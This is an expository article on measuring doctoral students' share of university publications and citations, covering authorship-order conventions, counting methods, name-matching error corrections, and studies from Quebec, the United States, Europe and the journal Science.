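# The share of scientific publications and citations produced by doctoral students

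## Doctoral students, authorship and the different shares that can be measured

Doctoral students are enrolled in a PhD programme, which trains them to do original research. They learn largely by doing research, and much of that work ends up in the papers that universities publish. *On the shoulders of students?* (Larivière, 2011) found that about a third of university papers in the Canadian province of Quebec between 2000 and 2007 had a doctoral student among their authors. Counting only the papers that students led gives a different figure, as does estimating how much research would disappear without them. Interpreting any of these figures requires knowing how research groups divide their work and how they order the names on a paper.

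Other junior researchers work alongside doctoral students but need a separate count. They include postdocs, who already hold a doctorate and work in temporary research posts, and master's and medical students, who sometimes publish.

### Who does what in a research group

Research groups in the laboratory sciences are usually structured like a pyramid. A professor or other senior researcher, often called the principal investigator, leads the group, raises its money and formally supervises the students. Postdocs form the middle tier and doctoral students the base. *Leadership, Cooperation and Conflicts in Physics* (Reimer, Burkert et al., 2026) describes this arrangement in physics, where groups range from five or ten people to consortia of several hundred. Postdocs there often direct particular students from day to day, so a postdoc may have contributed a good deal to a student's paper.

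*The Economics of University Science and the Role of Foreign Graduate Students* (Black and Stephan, 2010) describes the same pyramid in the United States. It cites a study of 415 laboratories affiliated with a nanotechnology centre, in which the average laboratory had twelve technical staff besides its leader. Half of these were graduate students, 16% postdocs and 10% undergraduates. European laboratories have more often relied on permanent staff scientists, so differences between countries in the student share of papers may partly reflect whom laboratories employ.

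Students in the natural and medical sciences typically go to the laboratory every day. According to the earlier research that Larivière reviews, they work on both their own project and other lab members' projects, and they often struggle to separate their work from their supervisor's. In a small survey of graduate students in Quebec, more than 92% said a supervisor had helped define their project. Students in the humanities and much of the social sciences tend to choose a topic first and then look for a supervisor. They work mostly alone, often at home, and their professors seldom have a team for them to join. Professors in these fields are also less willing to share authorship with a junior colleague, even one who took part in the research. So a low count of student papers in history is weak evidence that history students do little research.

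### Two kinds of thesis

A traditional thesis, or monograph, is a single long text. An article-based thesis, also called a thesis by publication, consists of several separate papers and a text that ties them together. *What exactly is a PhD by publication?* (Nygaard and Solli, 2023) describes two common layouts. In Australia and New Zealand, the papers are usually chapters between an introduction and a conclusion. In Scandinavia, the connecting text stands on its own and the papers follow in a second part. The usual starting point in Scandinavia is three papers written by the student alone, and programmes sometimes expect more if the student had co-authors.

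The rules for a thesis by publication vary widely. *What makes a Thesis by Publication?* (Mason, Frick and colleagues, 2024) compared the policies of 192 doctoral programmes in Australia, Japan, New Zealand, South Africa, Spain and the United Kingdom. About half set a minimum number of papers, most commonly one or three. Just over a third required every paper to be published or accepted for publication. In 38% of programmes the student had to be the lead author of every paper, and about another quarter required this of most papers or of at least one.

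These rules affect the counts. A student who needs three first-author papers to graduate has a strong reason to seek first authorship, and a sympathetic supervisor has a reason to grant it. A thesis written as a monograph may contain just as much research, but that research won't appear in a database of journal articles unless the student turns the chapters into papers, which may happen years after graduation.

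### What a place in the author list means

In most laboratory sciences, the first author did the largest part of the work, which Black and Stephan call the "heavy lifting", and the last author leads the group. Two recent studies checked this convention against traces that authors leave as they work.

*Code Contribution and Credit in Science* (Brown, Slaughter and Weber, 2025) matched each paper's authors to the accounts that had contributed to its public code. It found that 69.8% of first authors had contributed code, compared with 9.7% of middle authors and 7.6% of last authors.

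*Writing Patterns Reveal a Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams* (Yang, Pei and Wu, 2025) used LaTeX files to estimate who wrote which parts of joint papers. LaTeX is a typesetting language, used by many scientists, in which authors can define their own shortcuts, called macros. When a macro from someone's earlier papers appeared in a joint paper, the researchers attributed that use to them. Across some 730,000 papers, first authors contributed the most. They concentrated on technical sections such as methods and results, while last authors leaned towards the introduction and the discussion. The method may understate what students and other beginners write, because people with few earlier papers have few macros to trace. Even so, the pattern suggests that first authorship is a better guide to who carried out a project than to who framed it.

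The convention has exceptions. In the earth sciences, all authors are listed in order of contribution, so the last author need not be the leader. Some papers name two or more people as equal first authors, which *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) describes as increasingly common. *Authorship ethics* (2021) summarises a survey in which 32% of respondents would give first place to the person who needs it for their career, such as a research student. If groups do this, a count of first authors will somewhat overstate students' contribution.

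A different problem arises where authors list their names alphabetically. Waltman (2012), in *An empirical analysis of the use of alphabetical authorship in scientific publishing*, estimated how often they do so on purpose. The estimate needs a correction, because names can fall into alphabetical order by chance. With *n* authors and an order unrelated to the alphabet, the probability of this is 1/*n*!, which is one half for two authors and one in 24 for four. If a proportion *a* of papers with *n* authors is alphabetical, the proportion that is alphabetical by choice is therefore

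(*a* − 1/*n*!) / (1 − 1/*n*!).

Suppose 70% of a field's two-author papers list their authors alphabetically. The formula gives (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 40%, as the proportion whose authors chose that order.

Waltman found that, across science as a whole, the share of multi-author papers that deliberately listed their authors alphabetically fell from 8.9% in 1981 to 3.7% in 2011. The share was much higher in a few fields. Between 2007 and 2011 it was 73% in mathematics, 58% in economics, 57% in particle physics and 33% in theoretical computer science. In computer science overall, however, Yang and colleagues found that contribution falls steeply from the first author to the later ones.

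These figures are old, but the custom persists. *Dilemmas and trade-offs in the diffusion of conventions* (2025) puts deliberate alphabetical order at 56% of two-author papers and 45% of four-author papers in non-experimental fundamental physics. In such a field, a count of first authors partly reflects where their surnames fall in the alphabet. If either author is equally likely to come first on the remaining two-author papers, a student called Adams will come first on nearly 80% of such papers and a student called Zhou on little more than 20%, even if they do the same amount of work.

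### What a citation records

A citation shows that a later document lists an earlier one among its references, but not why. The later authors may have built on the result, borrowed a method, disagreed with the argument or mentioned the paper in passing, and each case adds one to the citation count.

Citations also do not show which author deserves the credit, because they go to the whole team, as Yang and colleagues point out. They also cite the sociologist Robert Merton's observation in the 1960s that recognition goes disproportionately to established scientists, which he called the Matthew effect. Some citations to a student's paper may therefore be due to the supervisor's reputation, and the citation count alone does not show how many.

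Some research work is credited through neither authorship nor citation. Researchers rarely cite software, and Brown and colleagues found that 28.6% of the papers they analysed had at least one code contributor whom they could not match to any author. The true figure is probably lower, because when they checked 200 of these contributors by hand, 39% were not authors, about 30% were authors whom the matching had missed, and the rest were unclear. Measures based on author lists miss any students among the true non-authors.

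Raw citation totals are also hard to compare, because citation rates differ between fields and older papers have had more time to be cited. The usual remedy is to divide a paper's citations by the average for papers from the same field and year. The result, called normalised citations, is 1 for an average paper.

### Five measures

A small invented example shows how much the possible answers can differ. A group publishes ten papers in a year, each with four authors. Six of the papers are student papers, meaning that at least one author was a doctoral student. Four of these have one student author and the other two have two. A student is first author on four of the six. The ten papers together receive 200 citations, of which 90 go to the student papers. One of the students worked on three papers. If this student had never joined, a postdoc would have finished two of the three and nobody would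 have written the other, so the group would have published nine papers.

| Measure | Definition | Question it answers | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation share | Percentage of all papers that are student papers | How many of the papers did a student help to write? | 60% |
| First-author share | Percentage of papers whose first author was a doctoral student | How many of the papers did a student lead? | 40% |
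| Credit share | Percentage of total credit that goes to doctoral students after each paper's credit is split among its authors | How much of the authorship belongs to students? | 20% |
| Citation share | Percentage of all citations that go to student papers | How much of the attention goes to papers that students worked on? | 45% |
| Marginal contribution | Change in research produced when one student joins or leaves and everyone else adjusts | How much less research would there be with one student fewer? | 1 paper |

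The participation share is the easiest of these to misread. It uses whole counting, which gives every author one full paper. A share of 60% does not mean that students produced 60% of the research, because the professor may have been an author on all ten papers and the postdocs on seven. The credit share uses fractional counting, which divides each paper among its authors. In the example, students hold 8 of the 40 author places, so dividing the credit equally gives them 20%. Methods that give more credit to the first author would raise this figure.

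The gap between whole and fractional counts widens as teams grow. If 100 researchers write 100 papers with two authors each, the average researcher can list two papers. With five authors per paper, the average researcher can list five, although the group has produced no more papers. Leibel (2026), in *More Papers, Not More Output*, found a similar pattern among more than 200,000 early-career researchers in five fields of science, engineering and health. Recent cohorts appear on more papers than earlier ones, but their output is flat or falling when credit is divided among co-authors. Leibel's main sample includes only people who kept publishing for at least ten years, so it leaves out the many students who stop after the doctorate, though the same arithmetic applies to them.

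The citation share, like the participation share, credits students generously, since it assigns all of a paper's citations to the student side even if the student was one of twelve authors. The marginal contribution differs in kind from the other four measures because it depends on what would have happened without the student, which an author list doesn't show. It may be smaller than the student's share of credit if a colleague would have done the work anyway, or if supervision took up time that the professor would have spent on research. It may be larger if the student maintained an instrument or code that other people's papers depended on.

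### Research and training as joint products

All five measures treat the student as a producer of research, but a doctorate also produces a researcher. Economists call outputs of a single process, such as wool and mutton from sheep, joint products, and it is hard to decide how much of the cost belongs to each. *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research* describes one resulting problem: PhD students are part of the research workforce, but their number also serves as a measure of how much graduate teaching a university does. A group with more students and more papers than another may therefore have more labour rather than higher productivity.

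Academics disagree about whether universities recruit doctoral students mainly for their labour or to train them. The opinion piece *A fair deal for PhD students and postdocs* argues that American universities take on PhD students primarily as cheap labour, but concedes that many academics vigorously reject this and stress their commitment to training. Black and Stephan's account is compatible with both views, since they call the American way of staffing laboratories both inexpensive and an efficient form of training. They estimate that in 2007 an additional graduate student cost a laboratory about $37,000 a year, including tuition, and an additional postdoc about $52,000. The student is not necessarily better value, since a postdoc may get more done in a year and need less supervision.

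Anyone who funds academic alignment groups, university groups whose stated work is making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, faces the same question. Suppose a grant supports four doctoral students for five years. A funder who wants results within those five years should compare the students' marginal contribution with what the same money would produce if spent on postdocs or research engineers. A funder who wants more capable researchers ten years from now should ask about training value, which is the later research a person does because of the doctorate and would not have done without it. The two answers can conflict, so a funder who looks only at papers may close a group that trains people well. Looking only at the number of graduates has a different problem, because the funder may keep paying for students who would have become alignment researchers anyway.

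## Finding the papers that have doctoral students as authors

A publication database lists a paper's authors and usually their institutions, but it doesn't record which of them were students. When Larivière collected his data on Quebec, the Web of Science, a large commercial database of journal articles, gave only authors' initials and did not link each author to an institution. Newer databases give full names and assign each author an identifier, but they still don't distinguish a student from a professor at the same university. To find the participation share, researchers have to get students' names from another source and match them to authors.

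That match can credit a student with a paper by someone else of the same name, or it can miss a paper because the student changed surname or the journal spelled the name differently. The first error lowers precision, the percentage of accepted matches that are correct, and the second lowers recall, the percentage of correct matches that the method finds.

### Where the students' names come from

Enrolment records are the most complete source. They list everyone in a programme, including people who later drop out, and show when each person started and left. But they are hard to obtain. Larivière, for example, needed an agreement with Quebec's education ministry. The records also don't list publications, so researchers have to match students' names to the names on papers, and the result depends heavily on how well they match.

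Thesis records are easier to get, because national libraries and universities catalogue theses. They also contain more information for matching papers to students. If a paper has a similar title to the thesis and the supervisor is a co-author, it very probably belongs to the student. However, only students who finish have a thesis record. Among Quebec students who started between 2000 and 2002, more than half of those in health, natural sciences and engineering had finished by 2007, but only about a quarter of those in the social sciences and humanities. A later count would include some of the others, who were still writing, but not those who had left. Thesis records also seldom give a start date, so researchers have to assume one.

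University payrolls show job titles and dates, so researchers can tell a graduate research assistant from a postdoc month by month. But payrolls miss students funded from other sources. Larivière reviews a 1996 survey of more than 9,000 American doctoral students by the education researchers Michael Nettles and Catherine Millett, in which 82% of engineering students and 33% of humanities students had worked as research assistants. A count based on research assistants' pay would miss nearly one in five of the engineering students and two in three of the humanities students.

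Surveys avoid name matching and can cover books, reports and conference papers that a database leaves out. They depend on who replies and what they remember, and students and supervisors often disagree about who did what. A survey of students measures how many students publish, not what share of papers has a student author. Measuring that share requires choosing a set of papers and asking their authors, or looking them up on lab web pages, which is practical for hundreds of papers but not for a whole country.

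The simplest method needs only the publication database. It counts researchers as students for a set period, such as five years, starting with their first paper. Someone who starts a doctorate in 2015, publishes a first paper in 2018 and graduates in 2020 would be counted as a student from 2018 to 2022, which includes two years of postdoctoral work. If the same person had published a first paper in 2013, as a master's student, the period would end in 2017 and miss the last three years of the doctorate. The method also counts physicians, engineers and others who publish without ever enrolling in a doctorate. Years since first publication may be adequate for comparing junior with senior researchers, but they are a poor way to identify doctoral students.

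### The Quebec study

Larivière's study is still the fullest example of the enrolment method. It started with the names of all 27,393 people enrolled in doctoral programmes at Quebec's universities between 2000 and 2007. Matching these names to the author names on papers with at least one Quebec address produced 313,367 candidate author-paper pairs. Most were wrong, because a student called Marie Tremblay would match every paper by any M. Tremblay in the province.

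To sort them, Larivière drew on an earlier project that had assigned papers by hand to Quebec's professors. That project showed which disciplines each department's members tend to publish in, so an algorithm could judge whether a paper plausibly belonged to a student in that department. According to the article, the algorithm assigned at least one paper to 80% of the students. The doctoral thesis behind it, *A bibliometric analysis of Quebec's PhD students' contribution* (Larivière, 2010), gives 88%, but that figure includes students for whom the algorithm only rejected papers. Larivière settled the remaining pairs by hand, often by finding the original paper online to see the authors' full names.

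After this, 31,738 pairs remained, about one in ten of the original candidates. They covered 25,159 different papers by 8,468 students, or 1.26 students per paper. The published results count a paper as a student paper only if at least one author was enrolled in the year of publication or the year before. The extra year allows for the delay between doing the work and publishing it. Large particle physics collaborations similarly let people sign papers for a year after they leave. Larivière included articles, notes and reviews, left out letters, editorials and meeting abstracts, and used whole counting.

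| Field | University papers with a doctoral student among the authors | Doctoral students with at least one paper |
|---|---|---|
| Health sciences | about 30% | 63% |
| Natural sciences and engineering | about 30% | 40% |
| Social sciences | 19% | 10% |
| Arts and humanities | 13% | 4% |

The thesis gives 33% for all fields together. An overall share can't be higher than the highest share in any field, so either the figure for health or the one for natural sciences and engineering was somewhat above 30%, or the overall figure is based on a slightly different set of papers. The result is therefore only precise enough to say "about a third".

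The two columns can differ a good deal. In the social sciences, only one student in ten published, yet almost a fifth of the papers had a student author. This is because the social sciences had more doctoral students than any other area and far fewer indexed papers than health or the natural sciences.

According to Cartwright (2011), in *Research intelligence*, the economist Paula Stephan pointed out that the data mix students near the end of their programme with students who have just begun. She was objecting to the link Larivière drew between publishing and completing the degree, but her point also applies to the second column. Someone who enrolled in 2007 had almost no time to publish before the data ended, yet still counts as a student without a paper. The percentages in that column therefore underestimate how many students publish by the time they graduate. The first column doesn't have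 this problem, because it gives a percentage of papers, regardless of how far along their authors were.

Database coverage is a bigger worry for the social sciences and humanities. The Web of Science covered journal articles far better than books, and articles in English far better than those in other languages, which matters in a largely French-speaking province. To address this, Larivière compared students with professors in the same fields, since gaps in the database should affect both. In the arts and humanities, professors were 7.4 times as likely as students to have at least one paper. The ratio was 3.8 in the social sciences, 2.0 in the natural sciences and engineering, and 1.1 in health.

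This is good evidence that humanities students publish less, relative to their professors, than science students do, but it is weaker evidence of how much less. The comparison depends on students and professors publishing in the same kinds of places, and students may well rely more on local journals that aren't in the database. Many professors also had all eight years to publish one paper, while some students were enrolled for only one or two.

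Another thing to keep in mind is that big teams raise the participation share almost automatically. If students hold a proportion *s* of all author places and are scattered at random, the chance that a paper with *n* authors includes at least one student is

1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*.

If each author independently has a 10% chance of being a doctoral student, the chance that a paper has at least one student author is 27% with three authors and 65% with ten. Student papers would therefore be expected to have somewhat more authors on average even if students had no particular tendency to join large teams. In Quebec, student papers had 18.9 authors on average and other papers 9.8, a difference due mainly to physics. Larivière takes this difference as a sign that students learn by working with more experienced colleagues, which may be so.

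The earlier studies that Larivière reviews were much narrower. Students contributed to 46% of the articles that one adult education journal published between 1969 and 1988, and made up 31.6% of the authors in a nursing journal between 1987 and 1991. At one German medical faculty, students appeared on 28% of papers (316 of 1,128), but these were medical students rather than doctoral students in the sense used here. In a study of three American fields, about 85% of the 1995 graduates in analytical chemistry had published during their studies, compared with 50% in experimental psychology and 35% in American literature. *Medical Theses and Derivative Articles* (2017) mentions a broader estimate from 2002 by the Observatoire des Sciences et Techniques, which put doctoral students' research at 10–20% of indexed academic research in science, technology and medicine. That is well below Quebec's third,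 but the two figures may not measure the same thing, since students can contribute to papers that don't report their own research.

### Newer data from theses

Recent projects have mostly used thesis records, which now exist electronically for many countries. These projects cover far more people than the Quebec study, but they were designed to follow graduates, and none reports the share of papers with a student author.

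In the United States, *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes* (Hong, Liu and Ni, 2026) started from 930,354 dissertations in the ProQuest collection. To compare the students of junior and senior advisors, it kept only students whose advisor could be found on a university faculty roster. It also excluded the humanities and education. This gave 355,583 student-advisor pairs, which it tried to link to OpenAlex, an open database of papers and authors.

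To link the pairs to publication records, they first looked for records that matched the dissertation's year and title, the student's name and the institution. They then allowed the institution, the name or the title to differ, one at a time. They also searched for the student's name among the advisor's co-authors. These steps linked 76% of the pairs. Five researchers then checked 500 records each and found that 95.7% of the links were correct.

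That accuracy figure covers only the links that Hong and colleagues made, so it doesn't measure how many of the unlinked 24% had published under a name or profile that the search missed, and how many had never published. Searching among the advisor's co-authors also makes it easier to find students who publish with their advisor than students who publish alone.

France has unusually good thesis records. Universities report each thesis to a national register as part of awarding the degree, and most people in the register have a permanent identifier from a national authority file, which tracks the different forms of a person's name. For *Doctoral Theses in France (1985-2025)*, Aboucaya and Jasim (2026) assembled and cleaned a dataset of nearly 480,000 theses from the register. They corrected 168 faulty identifiers by hand. They also found many records in which the first name and surname were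 swapped, and replaced these names with the ones in the authority file. An uncorrected swap could make a graduate's papers impossible to find by name.

The dataset contains no publication records, so by itself it can't show who published. It includes identifiers that other researchers can use to add those records, and the names of supervisors and examiners, which help distinguish people with the same name. Aboucaya and Jasim compared the French register with those of other countries and found that only Spain's came close in how it records the thesis defence, though it lacks permanent identifiers for people.

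The largest effort to link theses to papers is DOC-TRACK, a project for the European Patent Office that covers Austria, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom. Its final report, *STEM Doctoral Graduates and Inventive Activities in European Countries* (2025), describes how the team matched 1.1 million graduates in science, technology, engineering, mathematics and medicine who defended their theses between 2000 and 2020.

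The team put all names into a common form, generated variants such as initials with a surname, and looked for authors with the same name in Scopus, another commercial database. To cut down the candidates, it kept only authors who had published at least once between three years before the defence and five years after it. It also set aside graduates with unusually many possible matches, most of whom had very common names. For the Netherlands and the UK, which had especially many false candidates, it further required that the author or a co-author had at some point given an address in that country.

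For each country, people then checked a sample of several thousand of the remaining pairs by hand, using university pages, online profiles and other sources. Even after the filters, only 39% of these pairs were correct in France and 14% in the UK. The team used the checked pairs to train a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines the predictions of many decision trees. The model used evidence such as whether the supervisor was a co-author, whether the author had worked at the graduate's university, and how closely the paper's title resembled the thesis title.

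On pairs held back for testing, precision ranged from 93.5% in Germany to 99.0% in the Netherlands, and recall from 87.8% in Germany to 95.3% in the Netherlands. These figures are slightly too high because the team measured them after applying the filters, so any correct pair that a filter had removed did not count as missed.

DOC-TRACK found that 69.5% of the graduates had published at least once, during or after the doctorate. In most of the seven countries, 50% to 80% published during the doctorate. France's share was about 80% throughout, and Italy's reached almost 90% among its most recent graduates. According to the report, France's lead may partly reflect better thesis records and fewer people who share a name. Germany's overall figures are low partly because about half of its theses in these fields are medical. German medical students commonly write a short doctoral thesis at the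 end of their first degree, and many then practise medicine.

Such counts are hard to keep up to date because thesis portals can close or go offline. The Dutch portal that DOC-TRACK used closed in July 2023, and a cyber attack took the British one offline the same year. DART-Europe, which collected thesis records from across the continent, shut down in February 2025.

### Is there a newer figure than Quebec's?

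No national or university-wide participation share from 2020 or later appears to cover all enrolled students in all fields, as Quebec's does. Larivière told Cartwright that he would expect similar numbers in the rest of Canada, the United States and the UK, because their research systems are comparable. This is a reasonable guess by someone who knows the data well, but nobody seems to have tested it on the same scale.

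Students have been publishing more since then. The Innovation Research Caucus' *UK Doctoral Graduates Contribution to Innovation* (2026) found that publications per graduate in science, technology, engineering, mathematics and medicine rose from 1.6 in 2000 to 3.5 in recent cohorts. In other fields, more than 30% of graduates now publish during the PhD. Everyone else has been publishing more too, so the participation share has not necessarily doubled.

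The number of papers per doctoral graduate can more than double while the participation share, the percentage of all papers with at least one doctoral student author, barely changes. We can roughly estimate this share by multiplying the number of graduates in a year by the average number of papers each wrote during the doctorate, then dividing by the average number of students on a student paper and by the total number of papers. If a university system produces 1,000 graduates and 4,000 papers a year, and graduates wrote an average of 1.6 papers each, Quebec's figure of 1.26 students per student paper gives about 1,270 student papers, or 32% of the total. If graduates later write 3.5 papers each and the total grows to 8,000, there are about 2,780 student papers, or 35%.

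Researchers could use DOC-TRACK's data to properly calculate doctoral students' share of university papers in seven countries. They would count the distinct papers that the graduates in the data published during their doctorates, then divide by all university papers from the same country, fields and years. The share would be somewhat lower than one based on enrolment records because it would leave out students who never finished.

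### How matching errors change the result

Suppose a university has published 10,000 papers and a matching procedure flags 3,200 of them as student papers, which gives an uncorrected participation share of 32%. A check by hand shows that 90% of the flags are right, so 2,880 of the flagged papers have a student author. A second check, starting from a list of papers known to be by students, shows that the procedure catches 80% of them. The true number of student papers is therefore 2,880 / 0.8 = 3,600, which is a participation share of 36%.

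In general,

true share = flagged share × precision / recall.

One kind of error raises the estimate and the other lowers it, so they cancel out when precision and recall are equal. If both were 80%, the true share in the example would equal the estimated 32%. If precision were 70% and recall 80%, it would be 28%. Many studies report only precision, so readers cannot tell whether the estimates are too high or too low.

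Researchers who link names to papers usually care more about avoiding false matches than about finding every true one, so their counts tend to be too low. Precision was higher than recall in all seven DOC-TRACK countries. The formula suggests that DOC-TRACK's matches between graduates and author profiles give an undercount of about 2% in France and 8% in Austria. These are percentages of the count, so a share of 30% would rise to at most 32.4%.

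Errors can be much larger when names do little to distinguish people. Larivière's article gives no error rate for the pairs it kept, but the screening began with about nine wrong pairs for every correct one. If it had kept every correct pair and let through 2% of the wrong ones, it would have accepted about 18 wrong pairs for every 100 correct ones. Checking difficult cases by hand was therefore essential to the result.

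Precision and recall can also differ between authors and papers. A procedure that finds each student with a probability of 80% will find 96% of papers with two student authors, if the two detections are independent, because finding either student is enough. But a paper with 20 authors has 20 chances of a false match. Researchers checking a participation share should therefore take a random sample of papers and determine whether each had at least one student author.

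The errors also affect some groups of students more than others. Procedures that discard very common names lose more students from countries where many people share a few surnames, and DOC-TRACK reports that common and Asian names caused particular trouble in the UK data. A department with many Chinese students could therefore seem to have a lower student share than a similar department with few, and the overall precision and recall would not show this.

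### Time windows and conference papers

Even when students are matched perfectly to their papers, it is still unclear which papers belong to the doctorate. For a student who enrols in 2010 and defends in 2016, Larivière's rule would count papers from 2010 to 2017. DOC-TRACK has no enrolment dates, so it counts from three years before the defence to one year after it, or 2013 to 2017. Hong and colleagues assume that everyone starts five years before the degree, which gives 2011 to 2016. Of the three rules, only DOC-TRACK's would exclude a paper from 2012, and only Hong and colleagues' would exclude one from 2017.

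A longer window can only raise the participation share. Suppose 2,600 of a university's 10,000 papers have an author who was enrolled in the year of publication. Another 400 have no such author but have one who left the year before, and a further 300 have one who left two years before. The share is 26% with no extra time, 30% with one extra year and 33% with two. Some extra time is justified because journals can take a year or more to publish finished work. But a longer window also includes more papers that people wrote as postdocs or in their first job.

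Counting conference papers can change the figures even more. In Nettles and Millett's survey, 66% of engineering students and 57% of humanities students had some research output when conference papers, books and chapters were included. Counting only journal articles lowered the figures to 47% and 19%. In the smaller Quebec survey of 104 graduate students, just over 80% had contributed to some kind of publication, but only 41% had contributed to an article.

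These are percentages of students. Including conference papers raises the participation share if students appear on a larger proportion of conference papers than of journal articles, and lowers it if they appear on a smaller one. Researchers in computer science publish much of their work at conferences. Suppose a computer science department publishes 400 journal articles, 100 of them with a student author, and 600 conference papers, 360 of them with a student author. The participation share is 25% for the articles, 60% for the conference papers and 46% for both together. An estimate based only on journals would miss 360 of the department's 460 papers with a student author.

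## Counting the papers that students lead

The participation share counts a student who ran a whole project the same as one who contributed a single figure. The first-author share, which counts only papers with a student in first place, comes closer to showing who did most of the work. It is also easier to measure by hand, since researchers need to check only one person's status per paper. With a random sample of 400 papers, the margin of sampling error is at most about five percentage points.

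### How to count

The rule for choosing which papers to count affects the result. Selecting papers whose last author works at a university gives the output of university groups, wherever the first author is based. Selecting papers whose first author has a university address includes students whose project leader works elsewhere.

The next step is to find out whether each first author was a student when they did the work. Someone who ran the experiments as a student, graduated in June and published in December may appear on the paper as a postdoc at another university, so counting by position at publication tends to undercount students. A CV or thesis date can show whether the person was still enrolled when the group submitted the paper. Some first authors' status will remain unknown, so it is best to give a range, counting them first as non-students and then as students.

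Papers with shared first authorship need their own counting rule. The note that two authors contributed equally is often only in the paper itself, so someone has to open the papers to find it. Suppose a university publishes 100 papers. Eighty have one first author, who is a doctoral student on 28 of them. The other 20 have two first authors, and five of these papers have two students in first place, ten have one, and five have none. The students' share is 43% if one student in first place is enough for a paper to count, 33% if every first author must be a student, and 38% if each student on a shared paper counts as half a paper. If researchers overlook the notes and count only the name listed first, they could get anything from 33% to 43%. Counting half a paper per student is the most sensible default, because the result doesn't depend on the order of two names that were meant to be equal.

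Alphabetical author lists cause a larger error. If surnames are unrelated to seniority, every author of an alphabetical paper is equally likely to come first. Students' expected share of first authorships on such papers is therefore the average proportion of each paper's authors who are students. If one student and one professor write each paper, that share is 50%, even if the student did nearly all the work.

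Researchers can correct the total, though not the individual papers. Let *F* be the first-author share across all papers, *d* the proportion that are alphabetical by choice, and *c* the average proportion of students among the authors of those papers. The first-author share on the remaining papers is

(*F* − *dc*) / (1 − *d*).

If half of all papers deliberately list authors alphabetically, and students make up 20% of the authors on those papers, students will come first on about 10% of all papers because of their surnames. If students are first authors on 30% of all papers, they lead (0.30 − 0.10) / 0.5 = 40% of the papers on which author order is meaningful.

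### First authors in *Science*

In the best-known count, Black and Stephan examined 318 research papers from 22 issues of *Science* published between November 2007 and May 2008. They kept the 159 papers whose last author worked at a US university.

To find out who the authors were, Black and Stephan used the web pages of the last authors' laboratories, which usually list everyone in the group under headings such as postdocs, graduate students and technicians. They found a page for the laboratory, or at least for the last author, in all but one case.

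Lab pages are an imperfect source because they show who is in the group now, and only some list former members. *Science* often accepts papers within a month and prints them soon after, which kept the gap between publication and lookup short, but a student could still have graduated between doing the work and submitting it. Some postdocs have the title of research scientist, so Black and Stephan regard their count of postdocs as a minimum and their count of students as accurate.

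Personal web pages and CVs can also leave out details, because people choose what to put on them. *The Elephant in the Room* (2023), a study of industry's role in research on language technology, looked up hundreds of conference authors this way and had to record many details as unknown. If people with unknown details differ from the rest, leaving them out would bias the result.

Black and Stephan looked up every US author on the 133 papers with fewer than ten authors and found the positions of 550 of them (94%). Of these, 19.6% were graduate students and 22.4% were postdocs. At least one student or postdoc was an author on 115 of the papers (86.5%). These included all 42 papers in biochemistry, genetics, chemistry and nanotechnology, but only ten of the 13 in the earth sciences and neither of the two in astronomy.

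To count first authors, they included papers with any number of authors except the two that had only one. The first author was in the United States on 141 papers, and they could establish that person's position for 136 of them.

| Position of first author | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Postdoc | 57 | 42% |
| Graduate student | 41 | 30% |
| Student or postdoc, unclear which | 4 | 3% |
| Professor or other faculty | 14 | 10% |
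| Staff scientist, technician or other | 20 | 15% |

Students therefore led 30% of these papers, or 33% if they also led the four unclear ones. The figure may include a few master's students, since Black and Stephan counted graduate students as one group. With only 136 papers, sampling error alone means the underlying share could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 38%.

Students and postdocs together make up 102 of the 136, or 75%. Figures that differ by one or two people also circulate because Black and Stephan released a draft in December 2008 with 103 of 138 (74.6%) in the abstract and 73.7% of 137 in the main text.

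A more serious problem is that people often repeat the figures of 74% and 86.5% as if they were about students only. The 74% figure is more than twice the students' own share of first authors. The 86.5% figure is also too high for students alone, because Black and Stephan identified 108 graduate students on the 133 papers. Even if no two of them had shared a paper, only 81% of the papers would have included a graduate student.

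Counting only first authors also raises the share of postdocs more than that of students. Postdocs made up 22% of all authors on the smaller papers and 42% of first authors in the full set, while graduate students made up 20% and 30%.

### Beyond one journal

*Science* is an unusual journal to sample. It accepted 6.6% of the papers it received in 2007 and gives about 60% of its space to the life sciences and 40% to the physical sciences. Research groups may also put an experienced postdoc, rather than a student, in charge of an especially promising project.

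Igami, Nagaoka and Walsh (2013) report a broader survey in *Contributions of young scholars in team-based scientific research*. They sampled papers from 2001 to 2006 across the Web of Science and asked the corresponding authors what position each author had held. About 2,100 scientists in Japan and 2,300 in the United States replied, just over a quarter of those asked. The analysis covers university research in the natural sciences, including medicine. For first authors, it uses only papers that listed authors in order of contribution, which avoids the problem of alphabetical lists.

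In the United States, students and postdocs were first authors on 49% of ordinary papers and 51% of the most highly cited 1%. In Japan the figures were 35% and 39%. These numbers include undergraduates and master's students, who are more common among authors in Japan. They also rely on people's memory of papers published about three or more years earlier.

The US figures are far below the 75% in *Science*. But in another report on the same survey, Igami and colleagues found a student or postdoc in about 80% of American teams, close to Black and Stephan's 86.5%. So junior researchers seem to be on most papers well beyond *Science*, but they do not lead three quarters of them.

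High citation counts do little to explain the gap, since junior researchers led almost the same share of the top 1% of papers as of the rest. The mix of fields probably matters more. Among ordinary American papers, junior researchers led 61% in the life sciences and more than half in the physical sciences. Their overall share was 49%, so their share in medicine must have been lower.

Students alone led at most 49% of ordinary American papers. If they made up about two fifths of the junior group, as they did in *Science*, they would have led about 20%. The true figure is probably higher, because Igami and colleagues found that students led ordinary papers more often than highly cited ones. A first-author share of 20% to 30% is therefore a reasonable estimate for American university research in the natural sciences at that time, though nobody appears to have measured it directly.

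Evidence from other fields is thin. *AI-Assisted Curation of Conference Scholarship* (2026) compiled about 70,000 author records from a large American social work conference between 2005 and 2026. Doctoral students made up 19.0% of the records, almost as many as assistant professors, and were consistently common among first authors. But these records cover conference presentations, and many presentations never become papers.

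Other large studies, such as *Translating AI into scientific impact* (2026), group first authors by years since their first publication. As explained earlier, this is a poor way to identify doctoral students.

### Computer science and machine learning

No published study appears to report what percentage of papers at a major machine learning conference have a doctoral student as first author. The available figures cover either authors in any position or people who answered a survey.

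*A survey of accepted authors in computer systems conferences* (Frachtenberg and Koster, 2020) is the most careful of these surveys. Frachtenberg and Koster wrote to 5,919 authors with papers at 56 computer systems conferences in 2017, covering hardware, networks, operating systems and related subjects. Students that year made up 36.2% of the 918 who replied, or 39% of those who gave a position. Respondents resembled the full set of authors in gender, region and publication record, so students were probably not much more likely than others to reply. The survey did not separate doctoral students from other students.

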